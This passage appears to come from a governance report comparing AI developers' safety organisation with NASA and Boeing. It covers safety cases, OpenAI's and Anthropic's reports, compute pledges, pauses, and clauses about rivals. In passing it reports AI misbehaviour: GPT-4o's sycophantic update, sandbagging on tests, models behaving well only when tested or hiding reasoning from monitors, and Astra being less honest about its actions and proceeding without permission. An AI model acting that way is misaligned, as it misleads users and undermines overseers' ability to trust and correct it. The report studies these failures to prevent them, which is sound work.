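While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessing damage to it asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger without images that might have shown it. Safety staff attended the main meetings but said little. The accident investigation board traced their silence to a structure in which a single organisation, the Space Shuttle Program, controlled the schedule, budget, safety, technical requirements and waivers (permissions to fly without meeting a requirement).

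NASA managers who had to meet a shuttle launch date could also waive rules that might have delayed the launch. NASA tracked 4,222 hazards that could each destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

Funding and overlapping roles weakened the safety staff further. NASA's programmes bought safety services from its space centres, so a programme's budget affected how much scrutiny it got, and the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programmes they oversaw. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles, which served the centre, the programme and headquarters. The official ran a safety review before each launch and was supposed to independently assess their own work.

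NASA created a separate safety office at headquarters in 1986, after the *Challenger* inquiry called for independent oversight. But the head of the office had no direct authority over safety work in the programmes, which still supplied much of the funding. In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. A developer that moves its safety team out of research but leaves the team's budget with research would repeat this mistake.

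The board also found that safety engineering at NASA was too separate from mainstream engineering, and too weak, to influence the design of the shuttle. Its staff lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so they had to either approve the programme's work or argue in a meeting against people who knew more. Both findings support Chen's case for involving safety staff early.

### The independent technical authority, and what NASA did next

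The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, a body of engineers funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick, a reporter for FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte on the principle: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set the technical standards, and only it could grant waivers. It would also analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

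The board wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. It also told NASA to rebuild the office that was meant to bring together information on every part of the shuttle. Nobody in the programme's management had been responsible for a full picture of its risks. Constantin sees the same weakness in OpenAI's division by subject.

The board cited the US Navy's reactor programme as an example of success. Its programme managers must work to requirements that a separate technical authority owns. The engineers in that authority are responsible for safety themselves, rather than leaving it to an outside department. The Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Those rockets failed 2.9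 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. This comparison is weaker evidence because the board did not separate the effect of the checks from differences in the rockets and their funding.

NASA followed much of the advice. It created independent engineering capacity, gave its mission management meetings more structure and flew again in July 2005, according to the news site BTW Media. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations for returning to flight. But the organisational changes had not removed the physical hazard. On that first flight, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA halted flights again to redesign the tank.

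NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after *Columbia*, the last in 2011, without losing another crew. That record is encouraging, but NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of flying 22 more without a loss was about two in three. The inquiry is strong evidence of how a safety organisation can fail, but much weaker evidence that the board's remedy works.

The lesson from NASA applies only partly to AI developers. The shuttle had thousands of written requirements, whereas AI developers have few settled standards for a technical authority to enforce. OpenAI also spreads authority more widely than the shuttle programme did. Chen's organisation contains both the training teams and the safety teams, but under the company's framework it does not have the final say on releases.

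David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI until resigning in the autumn of 2026, thinks AI companies should nonetheless learn from such fields and bring in safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). A technical authority at an AI developer could at least decide which tests count, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and whether to allow an exception. These roughly correspond to NASA's decisions on standards, anomalies and waivers.

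### Can a company split the difference?

The most obvious compromise is to embed safety staff in research teams and give them a second reporting line. The research lead would direct their daily work and make sure they had access to the model. A safety chief outside research would hire them, set their pay and decide on promotions. The safety chief would report to the chief executive and a board committee, and could be dismissed only with the committee's agreement. It makes sense for one person to report to the board on behalf of the safety staff, because directors work part-time and could not hear every tester's complaint.

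*Columbia* gives two warnings about this design. The first is that the Houston official's several reporting lines confused everyone about who was responsible for what. A company should therefore write down which manager decides which question, and should not let anyone be the independent judge of their own work. The second is that if research pays for the embedded testers, their reporting line to the board may exist only on the organisation chart.

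Researchers may also stop talking freely to a colleague who reports on them to someone else, a risk the inquiry does not address. Embedding would then lose its main advantage. The Navy's reactor programme seems to have reduced this problem by treating disagreement as normal. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to examine the proposal critically itself. It is unclear whether an AI company could copy that habit quickly, since the Navy had decades to develop it.

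Some companies could divide the work by task instead. Engineers who build safeguards would stay in research, while a smaller group outside it would try to break the safeguards and judge in writing whether they were good enough. Researchers would then no longer judge their own safeguards. This arrangement costs more because both groups need similar skills, and the outside group may fall behind technically. The Navy regularly moves key headquarters staff into field posts to keep their knowledge current. An AI developer could do the same with its evaluators, though an evaluator who expected to join the training team next year might hesitate to criticise its work.

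A task force that studied the shuttle in 2002 proposed a stronger arrangement, in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body would each hold one of three "keys", and a launch would need all three. The *Columbia* board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch. An AI developer that adopted the proposal would give its safety staff power over decisions, not only a reporting line, so the objections to a safety veto would apply again.

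Embedding safety staff in the research organisation, with their pay and budget controlled from outside it, looks like the best starting point of these designs, combined with separate judges for the most dangerous capabilities. It keeps most of what Chen wanted from integration, and a company could begin with the few people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the invented case, the embedded tester would report that the model had changed since the trial began. The safety chief would then decide whether the trial still counted as evidence. The head of research, who wanted to launch on the first of the month, could not change that decision or cut the tester's pay for raising the problem.

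## Which documents put the evidence before all three functions?

No document that OpenAI or Anthropic has publicly described gives safety, capability and commercial staff the same up-to-date evidence. OpenAI's paired reports on capabilities and safeguards inform the decision on a single release and go to a group of senior reviewers. Anthropic's Risk Report reaches many more employees but appears only every three to six months. A safety case could link evidence to a decision more closely than either. OpenAI began adopting safety cases in autumn 2026 but still describes a fully rigorous one as an aspiration.

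### OpenAI's paired reports

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report before it advises on a deployment. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Capabilities Report replaces the Preparedness Scorecard, and the Safeguards Report gives more detail on how the company designs protections and verifies that they work.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is meaningful help to a novice, measured against what the novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, two executives cannot reach different answers by assuming different ones. By this standard, a trial would understate what the model adds if the comparison group had better tools than those available in 2021. That would happen in the invented trial if the beginners who worked without the model had a 2026 search engine that answers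 questions with AI.

Because a High rating requires specific safeguards, a product manager who learns of it knows roughly what the company has to finish before launch. An inconclusive trial is harder to use because it may not settle the rating. OpenAI suggests two responses to one source of doubt, sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. Staff can find a way to draw out the model's full ability, or assume a cautious upper estimate of it. An upper estimate would also suit a trial that was inconclusive only because it was too small.

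Anthropic introduced a similar pair of reports in October 2024 and now uses the Risk Report instead. One argument for a single document is that two reports can each be sound without fitting together. For example, the Capabilities Report might cover beginners typing questions into a chat window, and the Safeguards Report might cover a filter on that window. If the new customer's contract gives access by an unfiltered route, someone would have to read both reports alongside the contract to notice the problem.

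### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In each Risk Report, Anthropic's experts explain which catastrophic threats they considered and why, and give the test results for each model, the protections and how well they work. For each threat, they assess the absolute risk that remains, without any discount for what rivals' models already make possible. They then judge the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it and set out plans for reducing it.

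Colleagues then criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The experts may improve the text in response, but the two executives who approve the report also receive the criticism. Otherwise, they might never learn what the critics objected to.

Anthropic must also use each Risk Report to review its own recent conduct, including noteworthy changes to its protections since the last report. It promises either to maintain the protections it describes there or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. Suppose the invented company had the same rule, and its sales team wanted to switch off the biology filter for one large customer. Somebody would have to explain that exemption in the next report, which would give sales staff a reason to read it and safety staff a reason to ask what the sales team had promised.

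At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the full text. Anthropic narrowed the circulation because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The 200 readers also act as a check on the public version, since they can raise concerns if it omits something an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. But the policy specifies only the number of readers, so Anthropic could comply without including anyone from product or sales. Requiring readers from all three functions would take very little effort.

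The report's timetable limits its use in launch decisions. A product manager planning next month's release may have only a report from the spring, which covers older models. Anthropic aims to make up for the longer interval between reports by making them more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model.

### A public list of goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safety goals with target dates. In October 2026 there were five. One was to have central records of all critical AI development work by January 2027. AI systems would search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour. Another was to make a wide range of security improvements by July 2027. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted list.

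Many of the goals require departments with separate reporting lines to work together, and Anthropic hopes that a public date will force them to. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the work can require sacrifices from parts of the company and conflict with immediate commercial priorities. The Roadmap therefore informs decisions about staff and budgets more than launch decisions. In May, for example, Anthropic postponed a study of extreme security practices from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It published the reason, which few companies do when one safety project takes resources from another.

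Some goals have a clear test of success. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and altered goals, includes a February 2026 goal to develop an internal method of bypassing the company's own biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such flaws. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. In October it reported that, in 24 comparisons on its biological weapons filters, an automated system had beaten the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. The system took a day or two, while the outsiders took weeks or months.

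A goal on data retention dealt more directly with the conflict between safety and sales. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" to reassure them about sensitive information, but offering it to everyone would greatly hamper efforts to detect misuse. Staff finished the promised internal analysis in March, three days early. In May, the company decided against a follow-up goal because it had started a major project on data retention and thought other internal processes would keep that project moving. That may be right, but the goal that most directly set a commercial promise against a safety need came off the public list before anyone outside the company could see how it had resolved the conflict.

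In October, Anthropic also retired an alignment goal that had included auditing any significantly more capable model before public release. It reported that it had done much of the work and would keep its published principles for its models up to date, but it did not restate the commitment to audit before release. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Roadmap entries are "public goals" and not commitments, which Anthropic also says. A flexible list is reasonable for research that may fail, but a condition of release does not belong on it, because the company can remove the condition by retiring the goal.

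### How a safety case works

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Someone therefore has to decide what risk is acceptable before anyone can finish the argument. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that the method can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, though they see open questions about how to do it.

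A safety case for the invented launch might look like this:

- **Claim:** Selling this version of the model, with its biology filter on, does not make it significantly more likely that a beginner will make a biological weapon.
- **Argument:** Either the model gives beginners too little help to matter, or the filter blocks that help. Thieves also cannot easily take an unfiltered copy.
- **Evidence:** The weapons trial, experts' attempts to get past the filter, and a security review.
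- **Lapse conditions:** The company retrains the model, gives a customer unfiltered access, learns of a reliable way round the filter, or gets a new trial result that contradicts the old one.

The inconclusive trial matters less than the ten-day argument over it suggests. With a strong filter, the claim can hold even if the model helps beginners a good deal, but with a weak one it depends almost entirely on a trial too small to support it. The company might learn more in ten days by trying to get past the filter than by repeating the trial.

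Testing each protection alone is not enough to support such a claim. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test protections separately and together, because parts that work in isolation can fail in combination. Some developers have also begun to document these tests in a form inspired by safety cases and to use the results to estimate residual risk.

The argument has to change as models improve. Anthropic expects that a first case against sabotage by a model may be simple and rely mostly on what the model cannot do. As that inability becomes harder to show, a developer will probably also need evidence that it restricts and monitors the model, and that the model has no tendency to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, the developer must also consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

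Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations that OpenAI has brought in to assess its models, is working on claims of this kind. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
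4. Developers could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence, because the developer might have missed the attempts. A safety case should show this dependence, so that a failure of the fourth claim automatically reopens the third.

### When the claim lapses

A safety case applies to a particular system in a particular context, so it stops supporting a decision when either changes. It also lapses when new evidence invalidates a step in its argument. The company should write down these conditions before approval and name someone to watch each one. Otherwise the people who want to continue will decide, after the fact, whether a change was large enough to count. In the invented example, the old version's safety case would no longer apply after a late round of training,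 even if everyone expected the new version to behave the same way.

Anthropic and OpenAI have weaker versions of this rule. Anthropic publishes a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and OpenAI promises to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges. In both cases, a model can stay in use in the meantime. Under a true lapse, permission to use the model ends until someone renews it. That would be disruptive if every small update triggered it, so the rule needs to cover a new round of training but not a corrected spelling error in the product.

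### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier reinforcement learning. It called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would struggle to make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI said that safety cases were among the new processes it had introduced and that its requirements were slowing releases. The company has changed its practice, but adopting safety cases does not ensure that the arguments in them are strong.

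According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. This would give the head of safety a veto over training, although OpenAI's published framework gives no safety leader a veto over releases.

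Research leaders would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is a sensible response to the incentive problem Holmström and Milgrom described, but the leaders who want the training run would also be responsible for the argument that it is safe. The guidelines partly address this with "pre-mortems", according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In a pre-mortem, staff imagine that a plan has failed and work out why, which gives doubters a reason to speak before the decision.

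Thezvi considers the guidelines far better than existing practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that a company can complete every measure the guidelines list and still have no argument that the measures together make the model safe, which a safety case requires.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends storing records of AI agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and setting limits on how often models recognise that they are being tested, with work stopping if those limits are exceeded. Both measures would improve the evidence. The newspaper also reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, so they connect the safety and capability functions but give product and sales staff no role. The case would not cover a contract that changed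 who could use the model.

### Tying a rising danger to a stronger protection

Risk managers use key risk indicators to measure how a danger is growing and key control indicators to measure how well a protection works. By pairing them, a company can decide in advance how well the protection must work when the danger reaches a certain level. OpenAI's thresholds work roughly like this, though they are mostly stated in words. For AI that improves itself, OpenAI also separates an early sign from a late one. The early sign is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the late sign is that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

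Suppose the invented company measures danger as the extra share of beginners who complete a hazardous laboratory task with the model's help. It measures protection as the share of dangerous requests that the filter blocks, and it will accept an average gain of up to 0.25 percentage points after filtering. If the model adds 5 points, the filter must block at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests (5 × 0.05 = 0.25). If the model adds 20 points, the filter must block at least 98.75 per cent (20 × 0.0125 = 0.25).

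The small trial is now useful. If the true gain could plausibly be between 0 and 20 points, the company plans for 20. Engineers then know what the filter has to achieve, and the sales team knows that the launch depends on a filter test that might take days rather than a second trial that might take months.

This calculation overstates how well the filter works, because it assumes that each person makes only one attempt. Someone who tries 50 different phrasings, each with an independent 1.25 per cent chance of success, has about a 47 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A better control indicator would measure how long skilled attackers need to beat the filter.

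The main difficulty with indicators is choosing the right number. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It made the change partly because the tests might miss new risks or exaggerate familiar ones. It revised its threshold for automated research twice between April and July 2026 and admits the idea has been hard to put into practice. Indicators therefore work best inside a safety case, where the company must explain why the number represents the danger.

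### Three tests for the documents

The table compares the documents by what their rules require or, for safety cases and indicators, by how the methods should work.

| Document | Can a product manager act on it? | Is the uncertainty clear? | Is it current between releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paired reports | Yes, once the model has a threshold rating | Partly: reviewers assess residual risk, but a rating can hide a close call | Weakly: OpenAI reassesses if new evidence emerges |
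| Risk Report | Partly: it identifies protections the company must keep or account for | Probably, since approvers also see the criticism | Partly: every three to six months, with some extra analyses |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Yes, if the manager's team has a goal | Many goals have had a stated level of confidence, but about success and not danger | Yes, through dated updates |
| Safety case | Yes, if it has specific conditions | Yes, if weak evidence is visible in the argument | Only if someone watches the lapse conditions |
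| Paired indicators | Yes, most directly | Only if staff give a range | Yes, if staff keep measuring |
| System card | Partly: it describes limits and protections at launch | It depends on the authors | No, unless the company revises it |

Product managers can most easily act on a safety finding that is also a product flaw. Thezvi reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission. Altman described this as part of the normal course of business. Customers would dislike such a model, so the safety and commercial functions had the same reason to hold it back. They don't share a reason like this for biological weapons, because ordinary customers never ask for one and notice only the filter that gets in their way. A product manager most needs a document with a clear condition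 in cases like this.

### Why a system card is not enough

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests, abilities and protections. Under Anthropic's policy, the company can publish its analysis of a new model's risks in the system card. But the developer finishes the card after making most of the decisions. By then the company has trained the model, staff may have used it for weeks, and in the invented case the sales team has signed a contract.

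The launch schedule also limits the care that goes into it. David Robinson, who led the writing of these reports at OpenAI, wrote after resigning that it was failing to take the care he thought necessary "as the company springs from one launch to the next", according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Robinson also warned that models may recognise alignment tests and behave well only during them. A card that reports good test results without discussing that possibility would mislead readers even if every number were correct.

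A system card describes one model on one date, for readers outside the company. It is a poor place to record a customer's contract terms or an unresolved argument between two executives. The company will also keep changing the product after publishing the card. If the invented company exempted its large customer from the biology filter three months after launch, the card would still describe the filter, and the testers who had relied on it would have no reason to check again.

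## How do revenue, contracts and compute budgets enter the decision?

Commercial aims usually shape a safety decision before anyone meets to make it. By then the company has chosen which user measurements to treat as favourable, set how much computing power its safety staff get and made promises to customers. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a harmful update partly because user tests were favourable, although some testers had doubts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since delayed expensive training on safety grounds, so commercial pressure doesn't always determine the outcome. But neither has published enough for outsiders to tell what a delay cost, or who weighed that cost against the risk.

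### When users like the wrong thing

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, scoring each response on measures such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes that had looked beneficial individually, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

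The update then went through review, where it generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who talk to each new model said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of this work had yet produced a test that a model had to pass before launch.

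OpenAI launched the model despite its testers' unease because the signals from users were positive. It later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to judge it. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test even if it doesn't serve them well.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a few days of bad advice could reach many people. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

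Neither account mentions revenue, and there is no sign that anyone overruled a safety objection to make money. The episode is useful because it shows how commercial interests can affect a decision without anyone arguing for profit. A product team has good reasons to measure what users like, and that measurement can then count as evidence that a model is ready. The people who had doubts had no figures of their own to compare with the test results.

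In response, OpenAI changed its launch rules to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Previously, it had used its deception and hallucination tests mostly to track progress, and they had not directly blocked launches. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers.

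These rules fill a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which covers only severe harms. The version OpenAI published that same month excludes even persuasion because it doesn't fit the definition of a severe harm. When the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after poor results on honesty, it acted much as the new launch rules require. That case was clearer than GPT-4o, though, because the testers had measurements to support them.

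### Twenty per cent, twice

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the team. OpenAI pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

Leike resigned in May 2024, soon after Sutskever, and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had existed for less than a year. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to its promised share of compute, according to several people familiar with its work, and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

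The wording of the pledge made it hard to check. "Secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power later rose fivefold, 20 per cent of the original stock would be only 4 per cent of the new total. The pledge also covered four years without a schedule, so managers could say at any point that the compute would come later. OpenAI published no running total. An accountability account could have recorded each request for chips, the answer and who gave it, so that a board member could count the refusals.

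The same percentage came up three years later, in August 2026, when OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces in one step. They pass anything worrying to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

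The two figures measure different things. The Superalignment pledge would have given researchers a share of the company's computing power to use as they saw fit. Monitoring is an ongoing use of computing power that rises or falls with the amount of activity monitored. If monitored activity used 40 per cent of a company's computing power, monitoring it would use another 8 per cent (0.4 × 0.2).

A running cost of this kind is harder for managers to cut, because researchers can't run the covered training or tests without funding the monitoring too. Alignment research is easier to cut, because in a busy month the company can postpone it and still train its next model. But the monitoring rule gives capability teams a new reason to argue that their models are too weak to need monitoring, since an exemption would save them from using a fifth more computing power. The safety function should therefore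 decide what the rule covers, and the account should record each exemption.

Monitoring may catch a model attempting sabotage, but developers still need long-term research to learn how to train one that wouldn't try. OpenAI has also promised more computing power for understanding how its systems reason and act, according to the Free Press Journal, which gives no figure.

### The price of a pause

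*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in August 2026 was the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could resume.

OpenAI says that the stricter security behind these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face incident alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay presumably hurt OpenAI more than this expense. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's governance, reports that the company's biggest planned training run stayed on hold until the company restarted it on 28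 August.

During the pause, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment experiments to the new secure systems first, so they could restart before other research. Work on products for customers continued throughout.

Serving customers and safety work compete for the same chips even when nobody pauses anything. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that in September demand for Astra strained OpenAI's computing power so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Nothing suggests that monitoring caused the shortage. But when a company is turning away paying customers, it can easily see the revenue it loses by using chips for monitoring, while the benefit is avoiding an accident that might never have happened anyway.

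In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it too had delayed training, putting off the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

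UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security, monitoring and compliance teams, and that more than 100 others were due to follow. These moves may be better evidence of the company's priorities than the delay, because a company can make up lost weeks by training faster later, while engineers who have changed teams are not building the next model. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

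There are reasons to be less impressed by the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released new models on schedule in September and November, so the delay did not affect the products it was selling that quarter. The post also notes that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Anthropic raised $81 billion in that sale, and its shares began trading on 19 November. They closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise reveals little about what investors thought of the delay, though it suggests they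 didn't treat six weeks as a disaster.

Both companies found it easier to stop training than to stop selling. A delay in training costs money later and affects no signed contract. Anthropic has also given up more immediate revenue at least once. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably losing much of a lead of several months. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this sometimes happens but says that sometimes it doesn't, and that in other cases Anthropic had less choice than it might appear.

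### A contract can decide what engineers report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's safety policy. This is a sensible duty, but the policy doesn't define "major" or say whether the review has to happen before anyone signs. The timing of the review matters more than its thoroughness. In the invented case, the sales team had already promised access from the first of the month, so the company could only learn from a later review how much a delay would cost.

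Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a well-documented case of a sales promise shaping what engineers told a regulator. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020.

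Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and it marketed the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. The committee found that Boeing had agreed to compensate Southwest Airlines with $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed that training. Under that agreement, any technical finding that pointed towards more training could also cost Boeing money.

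Some of the effects were on how Boeing described its software. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They proposed to keep using the name internally but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing did not share the simulator result with the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator.

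Some Boeing employees checked the aircraft on the regulator's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Their formal authority and duty to the public were evidently not enough to protect them.

The comparison with AI has limits. Airliners have detailed legal standards, and Boeing reported to a regulator that could ground its aircraft. The crashes also had other causes, including design errors and weak oversight, and investigators who start from a disaster will find pressure that other projects faced without failing. But the same mechanism can operate wherever a promise depends on a technical judgement and staff know about both. An AI company meets these conditions when it guarantees a customer access to a model without certain filters.

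One remedy is to write the safety decision into the contract. The invented company could have promised access "from the first of the month or on completion of safety review, whichever is later", with no penalty for a delay on safety grounds. It might have had to offer a lower price in return, but it would have known this cost of safety before the testers had any worrying results.

### Clauses about rivals

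Competitors affect safety decisions even when no customer is waiting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both include provisions for when a rival is less careful, but the provisions work differently.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

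The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. A second dangerous model adds less risk once one is freely available, so the condition is easiest to meet when a rival has behaved worst. Staying "more protective" than a rival also allows a large drop in safeguards. If OpenAI's filter blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 90 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 91 per cent and still be more protective, although nine times as many dangerous requests would get through.

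The framework may also let rivals influence the decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This is part of the ordinary assessment, and the framework doesn't attach the duty of public acknowledgement to it, though any resulting reduction in safeguards could arguably count as an adjustment and trigger that duty. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by requiring the group to record how much weight it gave to rivals in each decision.

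Anthropic may use a marginal risk analysis to support a decision to go ahead. If it relies even partly on one, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Extra approvals from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are required only if the analysis plays a "major" role.

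Anthropic's policy also has clauses that work in the other direction:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
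| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay may rarely apply. If leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, including companies that publish little. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and its six-week delay is an example.

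The case for clauses like these starts with Anthropic's argument that a cautious company acting alone may only let careless ones take the lead. The cautious company also loses the income and the access to advanced models that its safety research needs. A rule that ignored this might keep one company's record clean while making the world more dangerous. Such clauses can also be defended on grounds of honesty, because a company in a race will think about its rivals whatever its policy is, and requiring it to write down its reasoning about them gives others something to criticise.

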